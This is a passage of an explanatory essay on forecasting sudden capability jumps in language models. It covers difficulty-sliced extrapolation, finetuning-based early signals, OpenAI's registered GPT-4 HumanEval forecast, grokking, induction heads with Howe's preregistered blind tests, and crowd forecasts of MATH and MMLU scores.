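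Ye and colleagues also filtered out every subtask on which all the models had scored zero. A forecaster in 2022 would have particularly wanted to know which of those subtasks models would start to learn next.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo looked for progress that a benchmark's overall score conceals. Their method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich, works as follows.

1. Choose a cutoff in training compute where the jump begins, and set aside all models above it.
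2. For each question, calculate −(1 − p)², where p is the probability that a model gives to the right option. The result approaches zero as the model becomes surer of the right answer. Average it over the models below the cutoff to rate how difficult the question is.
3. Sort the questions into three equal groups: easy, medium and hard.
4. Fit one curve to the scores on easy questions and another to the scores on hard ones. Extend both past the cutoff and take their average.
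5. Convert that average into accuracy, using the relation between the two measures in the smaller models.

"U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" examined 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where scores had jumped. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy questions rose, fell and rose again. For part of this range, the two trends cancelled out. For example, if the easy group falls from −0.2 to −0.3 while an equally large hard group rises from −0.8 to −0.7, the average stays at −0.5 and the models appear to make no progress. The overall score rises sharply once both groups are improving.

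"Easy" and "hard" refer only to how well small models do. One question in the easiest tenth of MMLU asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models favoured the right answer, but that may have had little to do with knowledge of American history. A question in the hardest tenth asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer a lower probability than any of the wrong ones, apparently because they didn't account for the word "doesn't".

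The cutoffs were about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs for MMLU, 6 × 10^22 for arithmetic and 2 × 10^23 for questions in Persian. The graphs run to about 10^24 FLOPs, so the forecasts extend to roughly 30, 16 and 5 times the cutoffs. They give much less warning of the jumps than this, because each jump begins at its cutoff. Wu and Lo also tried cutoffs up to 2.5 times lower. Most of the forecasts kept their shape, but one method's MMLU forecast failed at the middle of three cutoffs and worked at the other two. This suggests that noise in a few models' scores can spoil the forecast.

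The forecasts appear as graphs, without error figures. On MMLU, the forecast follows the later rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models misses it. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve does reasonably well but doesn't capture the acceleration.

The most promising result for a forecaster is that scores on easy and hard questions did not move in opposite directions on three other tasks, where models had improved steadily. If that holds for many more tasks, such opposing trends could be a sign that a flat overall score is about to rise. But Wu and Lo caution that not every jump may have this pattern.

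### Finetuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case in which every available model is still close to chance. Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that it makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that more examples move it to weaker models still. A forecaster can measure this shift for several amounts of data and then extend the trend back to a model that has only the few examples in its prompt. The equations are:

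score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^a + c

L is the model's loss before finetuning, and D is the number of finetuning examples. B is the score of a model that has not begun to learn the task. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A sets how steeply it rises after that. The researchers fit A, B, k, a and c together, then replace D with the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the forecast value of E.

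Snell and colleagues tested the method on copies of the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at intervals during training. The four benchmarks were MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar. Without finetuning, the 3-billion-parameter copies were at or near chance on all four, while the two larger models had risen above chance by the end of training. They fitted the equations to the 3-billion-parameter copies alone and used the larger models to find where the jump began. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats (their unit of loss) of that point, and all four forecasts succeeded.

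They then removed the better small copies to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast the jump from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed the tolerance, although an earlier one had met it.

The method also worked when the training data changed. A second OpenLLaMA series, which differed from the first only in its training text, began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss, measured on a shared set of text. The forecasts correctly predicted which series would need the lower loss. This matters because the loss at which improvement begins varies between model families.

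Snell and colleagues could not check one of their forecasts, because they had no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters. The forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that model's, which they translated into a model with about 325 billion parameters, or somewhere between 250 and 500 billion. By these figures, a tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous, because an error of that size at this scale could mean a model two or three times as large. Many of their errors on the four benchmarks were much smaller, however.

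Finetuning can show that models are close to being able to do a task without identifying the skills the task requires. Snell and colleagues do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. They also expect it may work less well for tasks that combine many different skills, such as those given to AI agents. A forecast based on component skills would be most useful for those tasks.

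### GPT-4's registered forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. OpenAI says it registered its predictions before training finished and used only information available before training began.

The company first trained smaller models in a similar way, none with more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well the smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from those models using this formula:

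−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that produce a correct program. C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. For example, suppose the left side is 4 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 2 for a model with a thousandth. Each thousandfold increase in compute then halves the left side, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 1. Values of 4, 2 and 1 correspond to typical pass rates of about 2%, 14% and 37%.

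The formula has the same form as the p^L equation for whole sums, but OpenAI needed only weaker models' pass rates on the same problems. It did not have to specify how many steps a program contains or which skills are needed to write one.

The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, and the report gives no error figures for the others. GPT-4 solved 67% of the full benchmark, compared with 48% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, but OpenAI gives no forecast of that total.

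This is still much better evidence than a backtest. Nobody could have chosen the groups or the formula to suit GPT-4's scores, because those scores did not exist yet. But the report includes no public copy of the registration, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it recorded and when. The report also calls HumanEval "one such metric" for which the company developed forecasting methods, without saying whether the company tried to forecast others.

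The forecast was also easier to make than a prediction of a jump. The average of the logarithms cannot be calculated if any pass rate is zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. These models had therefore already begun to acquire the ability. Snell and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that when an ability has not yet appeared, they can forecast to about four times the compute, far less than OpenAI's thousandfold.

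OpenAI gives an example of a task for which extending the trend from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline in accuracy. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision given the odds. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

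Wu and Lo discuss an explanation for such reversals. A task may contain a simpler "distractor task" that models learn first. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor could be judging a bet by its result. Models that learn this would score worse than models that guess, and larger models would improve when they learn to use the odds instead. If that is right, the single falling curve combined two skills, and a forecaster would have had to measure them separately to expect the turn. But the explanation came after such trends had reversed, and no one could have worked out from the falling scores alone how large a model had to be to improve.

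### Limits found in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's prediction across a thousandfold gap in compute has been hard to match with public models. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used almost the same formula to predict results on mathematics problems. They used the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and includes many checkpoints saved during training. They tried to predict the results of the largest model at the end of its training, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. They first fitted the formula only to models trained with less compute, then added models trained with more, step by step, and recorded how the error changed.

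On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate then settled at about 10%. For a model that solves 2% of problems, that error would put the forecast between about 1.4% and 3%. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, they needed models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

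They also tried a measure that might seem closer to the task, the probability a model gives to a worked solution supplied with the problem. The constants in this version of the formula stayed stable even when it was fitted to models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were only about as accurate as those from compute alone.

These limits come from a single model family and 128 problems in each of two benchmarks, so they may not apply to a company's own models. OpenAI had also designed its training to scale predictably and sorted its problems by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest testing whether such sorting improves forecasts.

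Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 35% answers correctly if the other three have 25%, 20% and 20%, but wrongly if one of them has 45%. So even when the probability of the right option rises smoothly, a forecaster can't predict accuracy without also knowing how the remaining probability will be divided among the wrong options.

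Only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark tasks extrapolate reliably, according to a 2025 study by Lourie and others cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). Patel and colleagues try to do better by having a model read an expert's solution and measuring how well it predicts each successive token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict some of the right steps. They calculate 80 such measures, which differ in what they count and which tokens they weight most. Using these, they forecast a model's accuracy later in its training run, across an 18-fold gap in compute, with about half the error of earlier methods.

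Better training methods can also make a forecast out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score attainable with a given amount of compute. For each of six benchmarks, they used models from one period to draw a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models from the next period. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. These included BIG-bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks that were difficult for earlier models. On hard mathematics problems, however, more than the expected 2% of newer models scored above the curve.

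Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so their study tests whether a forecast holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models. For mathematics, the same amount of compute produced higher scores as developers improved their methods, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low even for models no larger than those already tested.

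### How hindsight gets into a backtest

Ye and colleagues' results suggest how much it can matter when a backtest's designer already knows the hidden results. In the middle column of their table, the researchers used a tenth of PaLM's hidden scores to choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training, but did not train the network on any of them. This raised the share of variation explained from 15% to 57%. They did this openly, as a comparison, but a researcher who tries several designs and keeps the one that best fits a famous result gains a similar advantage.

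Patel and colleagues used their measures to rank 18 models on six reasoning benchmarks and compared the rankings with the models' actual scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. When they chose the best combination of three measures after seeing all the results, the correlation was 0.88. When they chose it using other benchmarks and only some of the models, it fell to 0.78. There are 82,160 ways to pick three measures from 80, so some combinations will look good partly by luck. Someone who picks component skills after a jump can also choose from many candidates the ones that best fit the results.

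Wu and Lo relied on hindsight from the first step of their method, when they picked each cutoff by eye from a graph that included the larger models. A forecaster working before the jump would not have known where to put the cutoff. They also chose the type of curve after seeing the shapes in the data. They fitted a polynomial of degree five, which has six adjustable numbers, to the easy questions and one of degree two, which has three, to the hard questions. They report that degree seven for the easy group, and degrees four and six for the hard group, did not forecast well. This is the overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober warn about, and no one could tell which curves overfitted until the later data were available.

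Keeping the larger models out of the fits was a strength of Snell and colleagues' method. But they compared different equations on the same four benchmarks, where they could check each equation against the true answer. The equation with log D did better than one with D alone. It may well be the right choice, but the four successes are not an independent test of it.

All four of those benchmarks were known to have jumped within the OpenLLaMA series, and Wu and Lo's main forecasts also concerned tasks that had jumped. A method that always predicted a jump soon would look good on such a set. To find out how often a method raises false alarms, researchers would have to test it on tasks that stayed flat as well, without knowing which ones they were.

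### The four questions

Nobody in this case named a task's component skills before performance on it jumped. The BIG-bench pattern is about tasks with "several components", but the components are not identified. Difficulty groups, finetuning and pass rates are different ways to measure weaker models' performance on the task itself. Testers could have used all three on the models of the time, although Wu and Lo's method of rating difficulty requires models whose performance has not yet jumped and a guess about which ones those are.

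Only OpenAI clearly settled its method before the result was known. It used a formula to extrapolate pass rates, which GPT-4's results could have shown to be wrong, and on the easiest problems they partly did. The formula's success on the other groups is good evidence that some abilities can be forecast from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, if those models already show slight signs of them. However, the forecast did not depend on breaking programming down into skills. For abilities that models do not yet show at all, the best result here is Snell and colleagues' forecast across about a fourfold increase in compute, which came from a backtest on benchmarks whose jumps were already known.

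## Induction heads, a component found afterwards and then used to forecast

Some capability jumps happen while a single model is training. Researchers can save copies of the model at intervals and study its internal workings as well as its answers, looking for components that test scores don't reveal. They have found several in small networks, and in 2026 one researcher used such a component to forecast when new networks would make the same jump.

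### Grokking

In grokking, a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 = 3. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained the networks on part of a table, and tested them on the rest.

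One network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all the entries right. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For another operation, when the networks had only 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%.

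### Hidden progress on parity

Something might have been improving inside the network during the long flat stretch. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) looked for such progress in a simpler task called parity. A network receives a string of random ones and zeros and must output whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, but it isn't given the positions. If three positions count in a string of 50, there are 19,600 possible combinations.

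A network that has found only two of the three positions can still do no better than a coin toss, because the third bit is as likely to change the answer as not. Accuracy therefore stays at chance and then jumps, even though the weights (parameters) attached to the relevant positions grew gradually beforehand.

Only someone who already knows the relevant positions can pick out those weights. Barak and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values, which anyone could calculate during training. But that measure is much less specific, because the weights of any network change as it trains.

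The parity result does not resolve the objection about real tasks that Barak raises in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, because researchers choose the positions in a parity task and so know its decomposition from the start.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had to find the components themselves. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data and learned to add the others after roughly 10,000. They worked out the trained network's method from its weights.

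The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies, which determine how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. If we ignore differences in how strongly the network weights them, a possible answer c to the sum a + b gets the score:

score(c) = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. One frequency is not enough to identify it, because at k = 14 an answer off by 8 gets 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the five cosines sum to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the one off by 8. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

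They used this knowledge to define progress measures, quantities that start improving before the test score jumps and improve more smoothly than it does. They also tracked two more general quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Behaviour | Does it require the finished network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Error when only the five key frequencies remain in the output | Starts to fall before the jump | Yes |
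| Excluded loss | Error on the training pairs when the five key frequencies are missing | Rises before the jump | Yes |
| Gini coefficient | How far the weights are concentrated in a few frequencies | Rises sharply around the jump | No, but one must know that frequencies matter |
| Sum of squared weights | Overall size of the weights | Falls smoothly before the jump, then sharply | No |

Restricted and excluded loss show that the network built its rotation method between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while its ordinary scores stayed flat. The test score jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

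Nobody could have calculated either measure in this form at the time, because the key frequencies came from the finished network. The frequencies also vary with the network's random starting weights. One other run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Halfway through training, an observer would not have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep.

A footnote describes a way around this. Researchers can calculate excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, which Nanda and colleagues say gives broadly similar curves. This requires no information from the end of the run, but it requires knowing that networks solve this task with frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned by analyzing a network that had already grokked. With that knowledge, someone could monitor a new network as it trains.

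Even so, Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) partly answers this question, reporting that the overall size of the weights changed the time to grokking by a factor of about 19, while the learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) changed it by a factor of about 2. But the relationship changes in networks with LayerNorm, a rescaling step that is common in language models.

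In a side experiment that bears on the digit-by-digit explanation of ordinary addition, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and tracked its error on each digit of the answer. Each digit improved in sudden steps, mostly at different times from the others. This does not contradict the Stanford explanation, which concerns models of different sizes rather than one model at different stages of training, but it does show that progress on single digits is not always smooth.

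### Two heads that continue a pattern

Language models have a comparable jump early in training, when they learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" appears again later. A model with this ability gives "Okafor" a high probability of coming next, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

The ability depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two kinds of head work together:

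1. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token information about the token before it. The entry for "Okafor" now records that it came after "Mrs".
2. An induction head in a later layer searches for a token that came after "Mrs", finds "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next word.

A standard one-layer model cannot form an induction head because the second step needs the output of the first.

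*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models at Anthropic, most of them at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using context. Their loss on the 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 nats below their loss on the 50th to about 0.4 nats below it.

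The researchers had first identified the circuit in trained two-layer models, so this decomposition was also post hoc. But they used it to predict how a new kind of model would behave. If one-layer models lacked only the first step, building that step into the architecture should give them the ability. The researchers changed the attention calculation so that a head could match on the previous token directly. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

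This is stronger evidence than removing the heads from a finished model would give. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removal shows only that the model needs the head at that stage, not that forming the head produced the ability. Here the researchers added a missing ingredient and the jump followed, whereas for the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3's developers suggested a missing ingredient that later models did not need.

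The circuit is more complicated than one head feeding another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identified three previous-token heads in one small model, each of which was enough on its own for at least one of the strongest induction heads to score above chance. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has induction heads that use token positions instead of a previous-token head. A forecast based on previous-token heads could miss an ability that forms this way.

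### A forecast from training settings alone

It is possible to estimate when induction heads will form without measuring any component. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different settings and fitted this equation:

training tokens at the jump ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the batch size (the number of text passages in each training step), and C is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the equation puts the jump at about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The correlation seems to describe how well the equation fits the same runs that were used to set its constants, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast of new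 runs would be.

This may be all a developer needs for many purposes. But the equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, even though real runs differ with the seed. The blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* uses induction heads as an example of an ability for which no one can predict exactly when it will appear in a training run.

### Howe's forecasts

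In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to make that prediction from the previous-token head. The first hint came from public models. In EleutherAI's Pythia models, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, after 1.07 billion training tokens, while the induction score was still 0.019. By the next public checkpoint, the induction score had jumped to 0.93. The previous-token head also came first in two generations of OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. But all the Pythia models jumped at the same checkpoint, so they could not show whether the previous-token head explains differences between runs.

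Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some sequences repeat. Howe defined the jump as the point where repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two tests in a row. Two nats means giving the right token about seven times the probability. The alarm went off when the score for a previous-token head in the first layer reached 0.10.

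The runs jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares the previous-token alarm with two other signals. The rank correlation measures how closely each signal's ordering of the runs matches the order in which they jumped.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, weak copying of repeated sequences | −0.03 | Not reported |

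Howe gave the loss rule an advantage by using the threshold that worked best on the known results. The rule still gave almost no warning, and in at least one run it triggered 25 steps after the jump. Loss puts the runs in the right order because it falls as the jump happens, whereas the previous-token head forms earlier than the jump, by about 15% of the run.

Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison, and the head only tied with the loss rule on that measure. The paper reports this as a failed prediction. The head is useful because of its lead time, but Howe made lead time a required part of the comparison only after seeing the tie.

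Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by predicting that the jump would come 975 steps after it, give or take 150. Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of this interval, and the jump fell inside it in all 15 of the others. This was a backtest, since Howe already had the results of all 30 runs. Using the component still narrowed the forecast to a 300-step window. Someone who knew only the training settings would have had to allow for the whole 1,750-step spread between runs.

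### The blind tests

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it, and trained new models under changed conditions. The first two tests used the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The third used a different rule because Howe had found that a fixed number of steps did not work for every training setup.

| What changed | Runs that jumped within the forecast interval |
|---|---|
| Wider model and fewer repeated sequences | 10 of 10 |
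| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate, with the revised rule | 5 of 5 |

Between the second and third tests, Howe varied the training settings to find out what determined the gap between alarm and jump. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed interval had passed its first two tests because the changes made in those tests happened to leave the pace of learning much the same.

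Howe looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm tended to sound about 84% of the way to the jump. The revised rule therefore multiplies the alarm time by 1.19, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36. If the alarm sounds at step 5,000, the best guess for the jump is step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. Because Howe fitted this proportion to known results, it is an accommodation of those runs. Howe then registered it before testing it on the five new ones.

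The revised rule covers more situations but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, which is typical of the original 30 runs, its interval is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step spread among those runs. The rule is most useful when the settings are new and nobody knows how long the jump usually takes. Five successes are also a small sample. If the true coverage were only 60%, all five runs would fall inside the interval about 8% of the time.

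### False alarms and blocked runs

A warning signal also must not go off when no jump is coming. The backtests could not check this because all their benchmarks had jumped. Howe created negative controls, runs in which the ability cannot form, so any alarm in them is false. In the first set, ten models trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer.

The alarm did not sound in any of the ten models without repetition, where the previous-token score never rose above 0.061. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and cause false alarms, so this prediction also failed. The likely reason is that the previous token is useless in this language unless sequences repeat, because the current token already carries all the information about the next one.

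Howe next designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Two earlier attempts had failed, one because models could not learn the language and the other because it was so rich that induction did not form in the time available. Howe correctly predicted that the simple rule would fail in the version that worked, where it raised false alarms in all 10 blocked runs, as early as step 650.

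The revised rule required both a previous-token head and the first weak signs of copying in the same test. Copying alone had also briefly raised false alarms in two runs. The combined rule, which Howe had set beforehand, raised none in the ten blocked runs. For the ten runs where the jump happened, it correctly predicted the order in which they jumped, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

This failure shows a general weakness of component skills as warnings. A component can develop because it is useful for something else, and then its presence is weak evidence about the larger ability. This problem was not visible in the original language because the previous-token head had only one use there. A forecaster who tracks a more general skill, such as planning, should expect it to have many uses.

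Howe reports no false alarms for the appropriate version of the rule across all 33 blocked runs in both languages. This is a good record, but if the true false-alarm rate were 8%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 33 runs.

Howe's work on grokking was less successful. It used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and on recognising handwritten digits. On the digits, a rule that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but the warning fell to zero when Howe changed the training method to hold the size of the weights fixed. On modular arithmetic, no rule could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Some networks that never learned the general method showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to succeed. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a preregistered check showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the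 training, not the approaching jump.

### How far to trust the result

Howe is the study's only author and is not part of a research group, and no independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository that Howe controls, not with a third party. The repository dates each entry, but it cannot show whether anyone ran the same experiment privately beforehand. The long list of reported failures makes selective reporting less likely. Howe has released the code, and replication should take little compute because all the language-model runs fitted on a single consumer graphics card.

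The blind tests used two-layer models that learned artificial languages, and Howe forecast only one ability in them, copying repeated sequences. The public Pythia and OLMo models suggest that the previous-token head also comes first in larger models trained on ordinary text, but they do not test the forecasts. Howe does not claim that the method is ready for the most advanced models. Developers usually train such a model once, so they have no set of identical runs for estimating the gap between alarm and jump, and no blocked runs for counting false alarms.

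### The four questions

In the case of the first jump, nobody had named the previous-token head as the component to watch until researchers dissected models that could already continue patterns. By the time Howe trained new models, it had been in the literature for years, and anyone could measure it at each step of training. The rotation method for modular addition has a similar history, except that the best-known progress measures also needed information from the end of the same run.

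Howe fixed the forecasting rule before each blind test, and the results could have contradicted it. One jump fell outside its forecast interval, and the fixed number of steps failed when the learning rate or batch size changed. The rule uses a delay that Howe measured in earlier runs rather than calculating copying ability from the strength of the two heads, so it is not quite a combination rule. Howe has no confirmed explanation for why the alarm comes when about 84% of the time to the jump has passed.

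A component found after one jump can therefore help forecast the same jump in new models. This helps developers who repeatedly train similar models and want to know when a familiar ability will appear. Such a forecast is not evidence that anyone can find the components of an ability that no model has yet. Howe advises developers to start by identifying the precursor circuit, but in both modular addition and pattern copying, researchers identified it by studying networks that had already made the jump.

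## Forecasts of mathematical ability, from school problems to open problems

Howe forecast a jump that earlier networks had already made. Since 2021, people have recorded dated forecasts of mathematical scores and achievements that no AI system had yet reached, and many of the results are now known.

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that progress this fast would surprise him.

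In June 2022, the record on MATH was 50.3%. The record on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam test, was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The forecasts were much closer on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, and one of those forecasts was slightly too high. By the end of 2024, the MATH record had reached 94.8%, the figure the forecasting site Metaculus used to settle Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

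The forecasts for MATH in 2022 missed by a wide margin because of one model, Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasts would have been slightly too high. Extending a trend from smaller models would not have helped, because the researchers who built MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. They thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were largely right, since Minerva combined several newer methods, but nobody could have predicted from this when someone would combine them.

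### A forecast built from separate gains

After that miss, Steinhardt's group spent an hour making its own forecast for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning as well as the numbers. The group asked why Minerva had done well and how many points further improvements could add. It therefore broke the expected gains into parts beforehand, although most of the parts were improvements to models rather than component skills.

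Minerva, for example, wrote many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. A smaller version of the model found a correct solution to at least 68% of problems within 256 attempts, about 25 points more than this majority vote got right. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore raise accuracy a lot. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt estimated where the gains had come from.

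| Source of improvement | Points expected in July 2022 | Points credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority voting | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
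| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a system based on GPT-4. Steinhardt's median forecast had been 73%, and he had given an 80% chance that the result would be between 55% and 90%. The zero for majority voting is a little harsh, because the researchers behind the record found a better method, worth about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the question's rules did not allow.

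This is a good forecast, but it is hard to know how much the list of parts contributed to it. The right-hand column consists of Steinhardt's guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. The guesses add up to 18 points, while the two records differ by 19.3. Scoring a prospective decomposition this way requires a post-hoc decomposition to compare it with, and whoever compares them already knows the original prediction.

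The group had also extended the past trend. MATH scores had risen by 2.9 points a month, which would have reached 85% by June 2023. The group guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the separate gains also gave a median of 71%. The same people made both estimates in the same meeting, so the agreement is weak confirmation, and the result cannot show which method worked better. Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd, which published no such list of gains, did slightly better over the two benchmarks.

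One estimate concerned a component skill, calculation. The group thought that calculation errors made up about 30% of Minerva's remaining mistakes, or roughly 15 points, and would probably be easy to fix. Steinhardt's breakdown a year later has no entry for these errors, so it doesn't show whether better calculation produced any of the gain.

The MMLU forecast had a much clearer combination rule. The record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla model, averaged 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva averaged 75.0%. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would score:

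67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

The weights come from the make-up of the test, so no one had to choose them. At the time, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, lower than a combination of two existing models would have scored. Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low and gave a median forecast of 82% because he expected further gains. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Splitting the test by subject had exposed an error in the crowd's forecast before the result was known, although the two models already had the abilities being combined.

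### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to what later happened.

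| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results were better than most participants expected, which counts against these forecasts. A low probability for a single outcome need not be a mistake, because an unsure forecaster has to spread probability over many possible scores.

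The superforecasters may have done worse than the experts partly because they had not heard about Minerva, which reached 50.3% on MATH at about the time they were answering the first round. Steinhardt suggests that more of the experts may have heard of it in time. In that first round, the superforecasters were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They raised their forecasts in the later round.

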